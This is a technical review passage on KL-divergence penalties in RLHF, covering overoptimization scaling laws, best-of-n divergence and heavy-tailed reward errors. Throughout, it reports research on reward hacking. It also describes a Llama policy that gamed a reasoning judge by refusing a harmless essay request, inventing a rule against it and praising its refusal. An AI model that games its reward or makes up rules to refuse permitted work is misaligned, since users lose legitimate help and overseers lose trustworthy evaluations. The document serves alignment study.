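In a more extreme example, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced incoherent text, but the error also reversed the sign of the KL penalty in a way that left the pull towards natural language intact. The model was therefore trained to produce fluent text that labellers would rate as low as possible. Labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the excerpt. The penalty kept its English close to the reference's but did not preserve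 the reference's usual subject matter. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

### Fixed coefficients before and after 2019

Ziegler and colleagues took the KL penalty from earlier work on music and dialogue. In that work the researchers chose its strength by hand. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, trained a network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note, then improved its melodies with rewards for following rules of music theory. They maximised

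E[r] / c − KL(π‖p)

where p is the original network. Multiplying by c shows that it is the penalty coefficient β under another name. They settled on 0.5 because those melodies sounded best to them. A higher c kept the melodies closer to the original network's distribution.

A learner trained only on the music rewards chose notes to which the original network gave a typical probability of 0.026. Random choice among the 38 possible actions would give the same figure, and the learner had lost nearly everything it had learned about real songs. The penalised learners kept more of that knowledge and still cut excessively repeated notes, the original network's worst fault, from 63% of the total to almost none. Each such note reduced the reward by 100 points, which at a c of 0.5 outweighs 200 nats of the original network's preference for repetition. In a listening study, people significantly preferred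 the melodies of all three penalised versions to those of the original network.

*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) applied the penalty to chatbots. The learner earned rewards for signs that users were enjoying a conversation, such as cheerful replies, long messages and laughter, and for asking questions. It learned from a fixed set of 14,232 exchanges and could not try out new replies during training. Without a KL penalty, it asked a question every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens, with phrases such as "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, it became polite and cheerful and wrote plausible English.

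People who chatted with the bots rated them on five seven-point scales. The penalised versions averaged totals of 14.0 to 14.7, compared with 10.6 to 11.9 without a penalty. The penalised bots drew more positive reactions from users than the original model did, but their quality ratings were no better. Jaques and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement in ratings to rewards that captured only part of what makes a good conversation.

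In 2022, OpenAI used the methods of the GPT-2 experiments to build InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow users' instructions. Labellers wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on these to produce the reference policy. The labellers then ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. The KL penalty had a fixed coefficient β of 0.02.

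OpenAI varied β and asked people to rate the answers. Ratings were poor at 0 and 2, and best at around 0.01 and 0.02. The reward model's scores are log odds, so an answer that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of comparisons. That one-point gain offsets the penalty for 50 nats of divergence at a β of 0.02, but for only half a nat at a β of 2. Useful and harmful values of β are far apart, but a β from the GPT-2 summaries would not automatically transfer, because Ziegler and colleagues had rescaled their rewards.

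InstructGPT's training made it worse at some standard tests of reading and question answering. On the smallest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, strengthening the penalty by raising β to 2 greatly reduced the reward and did not restore the lost skills, even with the original GPT-3 as the reference. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the updates worked much better. As in SPiRL's maze, the penalty can't directly preserve behaviour in situations that the training doesn't reach.

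Lambert reports that most later projects returned to a small fixed β or dropped the KL term. Hugging Face removed the adaptive controller from its training library. A target is most useful to researchers who need to compare runs at the same divergence.

### Safety training that survives later fine-tuning

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) returned to a chosen divergence in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, also for comparability. They trained two language models to refuse harmful requests, adjusting β by hand rather than with a controller so that every model finished near 0.1 nats per token from its reference. This rate is lower than in the GPT-2 experiments, but over a 200-token answer it amounts to 20 nats, twice the target for sentiment.

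They wanted the refusals to survive when someone later trains the model for another purpose. Ordinary training on mathematics problems, for example, can make a model more willing to answer harmful requests. Their method, FRPO, considers all the policies within a certain KL divergence of the current one and tries to raise the reward of the worst. In practice, this means maximising

−λ ln E[exp(−r/λ)]

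in place of the average reward, while keeping the usual KL penalty towards the reference. A small λ gives extra weight to bad answers. Suppose λ is 0.2, the value they used for safety. A model whose answers all earn 0.8 scores 0.8. A model that earns 1 on 80% of its answers and 0 on the rest has the same average but scores only 0.32. Later training could easily make its bad answers more common.

After further training on general instructions or mathematics, the FRPO models kept more of their safety behaviour than models trained to maximise average reward. They learned the new tasks about equally well, so they did not keep that behaviour simply by learning less.

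Sabbaghi and colleagues then varied β during the safety training itself. Up to a threshold, models that had moved further from the reference kept a higher safety reward after later fine-tuning. They explain that a strong penalty keeps the learner too close to the reference to find a policy whose answers are consistently safe. Safety behaviour may therefore be easier to undo in a model that stays close to its reference.

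They set the threshold by letting the divergence rise as long as the model remained helpful on harmless requests and its outputs did not become noticeably less varied. The experiment varied β only for FRPO, which has a particular use for a larger KL budget because it searches for consistently safe answers. Ordinary safety training might benefit less.

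## Reward model overoptimization: true quality at each divergence

Ziegler and colleagues would have needed human judgments at many other divergences to learn whether GPT-2's targets of 6 and 10 nats were too small or too large. Such judgments are expensive to collect. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the expense by using a large reward model in place of human judges.

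Overoptimization means raising a proxy reward past the point where true quality begins to fall. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Training against a fixed reward model almost always raises that model's score, but *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how quality as judged by people improves only at first and then often gets worse.

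### A reward model in place of people

The stand-in, or gold model, was a reward model with 6 billion parameters that OpenAI had trained on human rankings for InstructGPT. Gao and colleagues treated its score as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. They then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90,000 of these pairs. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. All were smaller than the gold model, to imitate the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

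The reference policy was a version of GPT-3, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on example answers. Gao and colleagues rescaled the gold scores so that this policy's mean score was 0 and one unit was one standard deviation.

They raised the proxy score using either reinforcement learning with PPO, in most runs with no KL penalty, or best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n involves no training. The reference policy writes n answers, and they kept the one with the highest proxy score. The table shows what best-of-n chose, with a 12-million-parameter proxy, for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

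| n | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score can only rise with n, while the gold score for a single question rises and falls. The gold score follows a smooth curve when averaged over many questions. The gold model is fallible too, since it scored the pothole above the sponge, the riddle's usual answer.

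### The divergence of best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n has a divergence that a short calculation gives without any measurement. Let u be the share of the reference's answers that score below a given answer. For that answer to win, the other n − 1 must all score lower, so best-of-n returns it n·u^(n−1) times as often as the reference does. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio:

ln n + (n − 1) E[ln u]

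For the winner among n answers, E[ln u] is −1/n, so the divergence is

ln n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 samples and 10.0 nats for n = 60,000, so taking sixty times as many samples adds only about 4 nats.

The calculation assumes that no two answers are the same. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is in general only an upper bound on the divergence. If there are only two possible answers and they are equally likely, the divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.7 nats, however large n is. The formula is nearly exact when even the likeliest answer has a probability far below 1/n², which is one in a million for n = 1,000. Long answers usually meet this condition, but a short one such as "A sponge" might not, so plots that use the formula can overstate how far best-of-n has moved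 on questions with short answers.

### Two laws and a peak

Gao and colleagues wrote their results in terms of d = √KL, which behaves more like a distance than KL itself does. Averaged over many questions, the gold reward R followed one curve for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, unrelated to penalty coefficients, and their values differ for each method and proxy. A larger α makes the gold reward rise faster, and a larger β makes it start falling sooner.

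Gao and colleagues found these formulas by fitting different functional forms to their data. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to data they had already seen. The formula for reinforcement learning must be wrong very close to the reference policy, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

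The gold reward under reinforcement learning peaks where the slope of its curve is zero:

α − β ln d − β = 0, so ln d* = α/β − 1

Putting d* back into the formula gives the height of the peak:

R(d*) = d*(α − β(α/β − 1)) = β·d*

To illustrate with invented constants, suppose α is 0.8 and β is 0.3. Then ln d* is 1.67 and d* is 5.3, so the gold reward peaks at a divergence of 28 nats, where it is 1.6 standard deviations above the reference. If a better reward model lowered β to 0.25, the peak would move to 81 nats, with a gold reward of 2.3 standard deviations. Lowering β by one sixth nearly triples the best divergence, so small errors in the fitted constants can cause large errors in a computed divergence budget.

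Missing the peak is less costly than this suggests. If x is the ratio of d to d*, the law becomes

R / R(d*) = x(1 − ln x)

and both constants drop out. The same table therefore applies to every reward model that follows the law.

| Divergence as a multiple of the best one | Share of the best gold reward |
|---|---|
| 1/10 | 68% |
| 1/4 | 85% |
| 1/2 | 95% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 92% |
| 4 | 61% |
| 7.4 | 0% (no better than the reference) |

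With reinforcement learning, setting the KL divergence to a quarter of its best value loses 15% of the possible gain in gold reward, while setting it to four times that value loses 39%. When the best value is uncertain, it is therefore safer to aim low. Overshooting does more harm with best-of-n, where the gold reward falls back to the reference policy's level at four times the best divergence.

### What moves the peak

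With the policy and the number of comparisons held constant, true quality peaked higher and at a larger divergence when the proxy reward model was larger. Under reinforcement learning, a single α fitted proxies of every size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. A KL budget tuned for a small reward model may therefore be too tight for a larger one.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of all sizes barely beat chance at predicting the gold model's choices. Training on 8,000 different comparisons brought an improvement that training four times on the same 2,000 did not. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how α and β depend on the amount of data.

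A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started from better answers, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. A divergence limit found on a small policy, which takes less compute to train, might therefore suit a larger one with the same reward model, although two sizes are weak evidence for a general rule.

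Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, and it reached a larger divergence before quality declined. Best-of-n only selects among answers that the reference already writes, while reinforcement learning builds each policy on the last one. Without a penalty, its divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that divergence can come from changes that affect neither the proxy reward nor the true reward, like the changes of wording that accounted for some of GPT-2's 8 nats in the mock sentiment task.

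A KL budget taken from a best-of-n experiment would therefore probably be too small for PPO. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL measures optimization well within one method but is a poor way to compare methods. When they compared the two methods by proxy score instead, the results looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

### The penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues also trained policies with several penalty coefficients. The gold score at a given divergence was the same for every coefficient. The penalty made a run settle at a smaller divergence, but stopping an unpenalised run at that divergence would have given the same quality. Penalised runs did, however, have higher proxy scores at the same divergence, so the gap between their proxy and gold scores was larger. The other experiments therefore used no penalty.

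The researchers warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters (training settings chosen in advance), and they mostly used PPO's defaults. PPO also limits how much each update can change the policy, which slows its drift from the reference policy. They do not know why this indirect effect seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty.

Lambert disagrees in his textbook, writing that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance, though training may take longer to get there. Several later experiments favour penalties, but most compare finished runs instead of runs at equal divergence. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), raising the penalty coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate. A ceiling on the reward had a similar effect. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model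 in RLHF* (2025) found that policies trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with a penalty than without one. One would expect these results if the penalty only stops a run before it goes too far past the peak.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports a result that is harder to reconcile with Gao and colleagues. In its instruction-following experiments, every run already used early stopping based on the win rate during training. The table shows how often a language-model judge preferred the resulting policy's answers to a set of reference answers.

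| Policy size | Before reinforcement learning | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |

The penalty helped at all three sizes, though it should have added little here if it were equivalent to early stopping. The comparison favours the penalty somewhat, because the researchers searched for its best strength while the other runs had no such setting. Gao and colleagues had expected that other settings might change their result.

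It is also hard to know when to stop training if true quality can't be measured. The method in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) stops when a detector finds signs that the policy is exploiting the reward model. Policies trained this way beat policies trained with a KL penalty on an ordinary reward model. A fixed KL budget needs no detector, but its limit stays the same whether or not the policy is exploiting the reward model.

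### Training directly on preferences

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative to reinforcement learning, has no separate reward model. Solving the first section's formula for the best policy for the reward gives the penalty coefficient times ln [π(y) / π_ref(y)], plus a constant. DPO uses this expression in place of the reward model's score and trains the policy itself to predict which of two answers people preferred. This training raises the preferred answer's probability, relative to the reference, above the rejected one's.

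Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether these algorithms also overoptimize. They used DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, to train Pythia language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of summaries, and tried seven penalty coefficients for each method. GPT-4 then judged the models' summaries against human-written ones.

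Under all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as divergence increased. When the limit was loose, most of the largest models did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse as their divergence kept growing. The 1-billion-parameter models moved furthest from the reference and declined almost immediately. The largest models were less prone to this decline, especially with IPO. Policy size mattered here, unlike in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, probably because the policy in these methods also serves as the reward model, and reward model size mattered in both studies.

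With win rates instead of gold scores, the formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The experiments confirm that quality peaks and then falls, but don't show which of the two formulas describes this pattern.

A method that never scores new answers can still overoptimize. Rafailov and colleagues explain this with three possible answers, A, B and C, and two contradictory comparisons, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. The training loss depends only on how probable A is relative to B. A policy that picks each of them half the time has the lowest possible loss, but so does one that always picks C, which neither comparison includes. Real comparisons also cover only a tiny fraction of possible answers, so training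 can shift probability to answers that no one has judged.

A drawback of tight KL limits was that models' preferences depended more on answer length, as they also did in models with few parameters. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a learner with little capacity, or little room to move from the reference policy, relies on the simplest feature that predicts approval. Correcting for length did not remove the overoptimization.

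Better use of the same comparisons may delay the decline. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) describes a version of DPO that showed no decline even with weak regularization and stayed at a much lower divergence than the other methods tested.

### How much divergence the data can support

Gao and colleagues left open how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose an answer. They treat the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. A policy with a divergence budget of K then gains no more than

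K/t + tσ²/2

for any positive t. The tightest limit comes from t = √(2K)/σ and equals σ√(2K), which explains why quality at first grows with the square root of KL.

The data sets a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and only a share p of those will be relevant to a given prompt. The policy has learned nothing about any other answer, so the most it can do is choose the best of about 2pM. Combining the limits gives

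gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Divergence beyond ln(1 + 2pM) cannot raise this ceiling, so the largest useful divergence grows only logarithmically with the number of comparisons. Doubling that number adds at most 0.7 nats, and multiplying it by 500 adds about 6.2.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They applied best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers per prompt and recorded the highest gold reward that each proxy reached. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M. ln M explained almost as much, at 99.0%, but √(ln M) fit significantly better for the two larger proxies. The pattern held when random noise reversed about a third of the preferences.

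The experiment supports the predicted height of the peak. The advice on the budget rests more on the theory, because the fits do not cover the divergence at which each peak occurred. Aouad and colleagues also did not train any policy by reinforcement learning, which would probably need more KL for the same gain. Calculating a budget in nats from the formula also requires a value for p, which is hard to measure. If p were 1, the 5,000 comparisons used for GPT-2's style tasks would support at most 9.2 nats. This is close to the targets of 6 and 10, but the true p is surely lower, and the theory leaves out a real reward model's ability to generalise from the answers it has seen to similar ones.

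Collecting new comparisons during training is another way to move the peak. Suppose a learner covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the law of Gao and colleagues becomes

R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

With the illustrative constants from before, three rounds would raise the gold reward at 28 nats from 1.6 to 3.3. The gain depends on the logarithm of k, so going from three rounds to nine adds only as much as going from one to three. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds with a gold model and found a similar slowdown, with overoptimization shrinking from round to round but the improvement beginning to level off after three. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust choice, but it left less room for optimization.

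### What a budget cannot fix

Every gold-model experiment assumes that the gold model is right. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a case where the gold model was badly wrong. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, as the gold judge and trained smaller models to imitate its scores.

When the smaller judges gave a score immediately, policies showed the familiar pattern of nearly perfect scores from the judge used in training and gold scores that rose and then fell. With larger judges, the gold scores peaked higher and fell later. Liu and colleagues tried penalty coefficients from 0 to 0.1 with the largest of these judges, and the gold score declined in every run.

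Gold scores kept rising when the judges reasoned before scoring, which seemed to solve overoptimization. But one policy, based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, had learned to refuse the user's request, invent a rule that forbade it, and add a note praising the refusal. It did this when asked for a 350-word essay on personal habits, and the gold judge scored the refusal 9 out of 9. The same strategy worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a public benchmark, where the policy ranked above Gemini 2.5 for creative writing. In 2022, Gao and colleagues had expected that their laws might break down once policies could manipulate the reward model, but they thought their own policies were too weak to do it.

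Whether a budget helps depends on the kind of error in the reward. Some error is plain noise. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent Gaussian noise, selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for lucky noise, and the true reward rises by only

Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

for each unit of proxy reward. With equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real. The true reward still never falls, so a tighter budget would only reduce the gain. Gao and colleagues link this kind of error to α.

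*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) attributes the eventual decline in true quality, and the coefficient β that describes it, mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after it has stopped helping. A divergence budget protects mainly against this kind of error, and other measures of divergence may do so better than KL. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compared KL with the χ² divergence, which averages the probability ratio instead of its logarithm and so penalises outputs that are rare under the reference policy much more heavily. Across five environments, χ² often prevented exploitation of the reward better than KL did.

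A KL budget is little help when the reward is already wrong for the reference policy's own answers, as it was for GPT-2's copied summaries. Gao and colleagues also leave out the gap between what labellers choose and what people want. Their curves are averages, so they do not rule out rare answers with hugely inflated rewards, which a learner might exploit while staying very close to the reference policy.

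## When a small divergence permits a large failure

Some flawed rewards remain unsafe even under a very small limit on KL divergence, because the divergence is an average over the learner's own outputs. A learner can produce something that the reference would almost never produce while barely raising the divergence, as long as it does so rarely.

Suppose the reference gives one particular text a probability of 10^-20. The learner raises this to 1% and leaves all other texts in their old proportions. The divergence is

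0.01 ln (0.01 / 10^-20) + 0.99 ln 0.99 ≈ 0.4 nats

The log ratio for the text is about 41, but the learner produces the text only 1% of the time, so it adds only about 0.41 to the KL divergence. If the reward model wrongly scores the text at a million and other texts near zero, the expected proxy reward rises by about 10,000. If the true value of every text lies between 0 and 1, the average true value can change by no more than 0.01.

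A KL penalty does little to prevent this. With a β of 0.1, the divergence of 0.4 nats reduces the reward by 0.04. Even with a β of 25,000, the policy that maximises the penalised reward would write the text about 0.2% of the time.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The example depends on a score that is enormous even in relation to the text's rarity. The upper tail of the reward's error, which is the proxy minus the true value, determines how common such scores are. An error is light-tailed under the reference if the chance of exceeding x eventually falls at least as fast as some exponential, e^(−ax), and heavy-tailed if that chance falls more slowly than every exponential. A normally distributed error is light-tailed and exceeds ten standard deviations about once in 10^23 draws. An error that exceeds x with probability 1/x³ is heavy-tailed and exceeds 10 once in a thousand draws.

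Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, policies within any KL budget above zero can reach arbitrarily high average proxy reward. If the true value is light-tailed, a small divergence can change its average only slightly. So as the budget shrinks towards zero, these policies can earn ever more proxy reward while their true value approaches the reference policy's.

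To prove the first part, pick a threshold t and raise the total probability of outcomes that score above t to c/t, for some constant c. These outcomes then add at least c to the expected reward. If F(t) is the reference's probability of exceeding t, the divergence is at most about

(c/t) ln (1/F(t))

With an exponential tail, F(t) = e^(−t), the logarithm equals t and the divergence stays near c for every threshold. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence falls towards zero as the threshold rises. The table shows this for c = 10. Every row adds at least 10 to the expected reward.

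| Threshold | Probability above it | Divergence if F(t) = 1/t³ | Divergence if F(t) = e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 nats | 10.0 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

The argument also applies to language models because a policy can reproduce any distribution over texts by choosing each token with the right probability, and the reward depends only on the finished text.

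### When the result does not apply

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. In two million samples, the number used for GPT-2, the chance of seeing a text with a probability of 10^-20 is about one in 50 trillion. To reach such a text, a learner would need a series of less rare texts with rising scores. A reader of *catastrophic goodhart in rl with kl penalty*, an online post about the theorem, objected in the comments that anyone watching the training could easily spot such huge rewards as outliers. The post originally said it was impossible to tell such a policy from the reference by its actions alone, but its author changed "impossible" to "difficult". The author remained concerned about future training methods whose rewards people might not be able to inspect.

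Kwa and colleagues also proved that weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit if the error and the true value are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true value has no upper limit. But independence is a strong assumption. In one of their examples where it fails, the true value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true value lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Nearly all very high scores then come from answers in that middle range with large positive errors, so selecting for a higher score never raises the average true value much above 1. They think a similar dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality decline even though reward models appear to be light-tailed.

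A controller that aims for a fixed divergence may not help if the reward is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues consider a learner that can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the reward, and how extreme the exploits are. More extreme exploits use more divergence, so to stay at the target the learner has to lower the quality of its ordinary answers or exploit less often. Once exploits supply most of the reward, lowering quality reduces the reward less than exploiting less often does. They therefore expect the learner to end up with little or no gain in true value.

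### Tests of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling (7 billion parameters) and a smaller model (1.4 billion). They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores on the Llama texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

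Random samples provide little information about events as rare as one in 10^20, so they also used a search method that swaps tokens to raise Starling's score. The best text it found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the Llama texts, and its log probability under the Llama model was about −1,340. Writing this text 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13.4 nats and raise the expected reward by only 0.02. In contrast to the opening example, the divergence is over thirty times larger and there is almost no gain. However, the search covered only a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences, so heavy tails may still exist.

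Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) made a later, more successful attack in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They passed a learner's token IDs straight to a reward model with a different vocabulary and left out the prompt, so the learner could look for sequences that score well but read as nonsense. Under a KL penalty, the learner's scores had a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. The score from a second reward model, which received the decoded text, first rose and then fell. This shows that a learner can find extreme scores, but the tail was measured on trained policies, and the theorem concerns the reference policy. The setup also differs from ordinary training, in which the reward model receives the prompt and properly encoded text.

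### Small changes in action, large changes in state

A controller that acts thousands of times can fail at a small divergence even without extreme rewards. In one of the simulations in *Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, a controller gives insulin to a patient with diabetes, and the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin at each step hardly changes the distribution of actions, but it eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

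Suppose the reference has a 1% chance of leaving a safe state at each step, and the learner doubles this to 2%. After 100 steps, the learner has an 87% chance of having left, compared with 63% for the reference, although the divergence is only 0.004 nats per step. If both per-step chances are a tenth as large and the attempt lasts 1,000 steps, the outcome is almost the same, but the divergence per step is also a tenth as large. A penalty on the average divergence per step can therefore become negligible while the harm stays the same. Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that almost none of the possible penalties on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true reward. Limiting the total divergence over the whole attempt avoids part of the problem, because that total is about 0.17 nats in both versions.

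They propose penalising divergence between occupancy measures instead. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends in each state, or in each combination of state and action, with later steps counting less. If the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of r under the reference's occupancy measure, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

Both gains are measured in standard deviations under the reference policy, and χ² is the divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5, but a proxy gain of 0.6 does not guarantee any.

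The table gives median true rewards over five seeds, with the best penalty coefficient for each method. Higher is better.

| Simulation | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on occupancy | χ² on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
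| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

For glucose, the penalty on actions prevented disaster but did not improve on the reference. Training on the true reward scored −43.4, and the occupancy penalties achieved most of that training's improvement over the reference. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best coefficients using the true reward, which is unavailable in practice, but the occupancy penalties also worked over a wider range of coefficients than the action penalty did.

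Nobody can calculate the occupancy divergence exactly in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues train another network to estimate it. Kwa and colleagues point out that a KL penalty on occupancy is still vulnerable to heavy-tailed rewards. For a language model that writes a single answer, switching to occupancy makes no difference to a KL penalty, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each text. The switch can matter for models that use tools or hold long conversations, where the replies they receive are partly random.

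### A reference that only imitates

Another objection is that a language model's reference policy, which is usually a prediction of what people would write, can give some probability to things people would never do. Suppose a trusted person never takes a harmful action, but an imitator gives it a 1% chance because the imitator's data cannot rule the action out. A learner that copies the imitator has zero divergence from it. The person's divergence from the imitator is only 0.01 nats, but the learner's divergence from the person is infinite.

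Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show how a learner could exploit this uncertainty. They consider an ideal Bayesian imitator that weighs every possible program for predicting behaviour and favours short ones. One such program predicts that the person will act normally until some new kind of event occurs and will then do whatever maximises the reward. Past data cannot lower this program's weight relative to the same program without the added rule, because the event has never happened. If the rule takes 20 bits to write, the program that includes it keeps at least about a millionth of the weight of the one that doesn't. A learner can therefore wait for the event and then follow the rule permanently, with a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 14 nats. More data helps only by making the remaining new events more complicated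 to describe, and this happens extremely slowly.

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. The learner played a teacher in a conversation of 256 tokens, and its reward was the positivity of the student's replies, on a scale from 0 to 1. Fixed penalties either failed to restrain the learner once it found a good strategy or stopped it from learning, so the researchers built a network whose divergence over the whole conversation could not exceed a set limit.

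When allowed 20 nats of divergence, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the teacher received a neutral reward of 0.5 each time. Most of the divergence came at the start of the conversation, because Mixtral itself predicts more empty turns once a conversation contains several. With 10 nats, the teacher was silent less consistently. GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's teaching to the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time, and to the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time.

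A divergence of ten nats can make routine a behaviour that the reference policy would produce once in 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would respond to a student with repeated silence, so the learner had probably moved further from people than from Mixtral. In longer conversations with the same total divergence, silence was at least as frequent even though the divergence per token was lower, and they conclude that developers should consider the total rather than the per-token figure. The experiment shows that a small divergence is enough for a learner to switch a reference to a simple pattern and keep it there. It does not confirm the theorem, because Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator and silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its reward.

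One proposed remedy is a more cautious imitator. It considers several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models assigns. The remaining probability is its chance of asking for help. If one of the models is correct, the learner's divergence from the real person can't exceed its divergence from this imitator. But nobody yet has a practical way to build such an imitator, it sometimes needs a person to step in, and it could prevent the learner from finding strategies better than any person's.

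### What the other remedies give up

The simplest remedy for heavy-tailed rewards is to bound the reward. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* converts the difference between an answer's score and a reference answer's score into a number between 0 and 1. In the opening example, writing the rare text 1% of the time could then add at most 0.01 to the average reward. The bound has to apply to each answer's score. Kwa and colleagues show that if only the average is bounded, exploits can still bring it close to its maximum with almost no divergence. Bounding also discards information when the true value is heavy-tailed, as in a trading program whose reward should reflect enormous losses. A bounded reward can still be wrong, like the one that taught Mixtral to stay silent.

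Another reply is to replace KL with χ² or the closely related Rényi divergence, which at order 2 is

ln Σ π(y)² / π_ref(y)

which equals ln(1 + χ²). For the opening example it is 36.8 nats instead of 0.4. With a budget of 0.4 nats in this measure, the learner could raise the text's probability only to about 7 × 10^-11, which would add 0.00007 to the expected reward.

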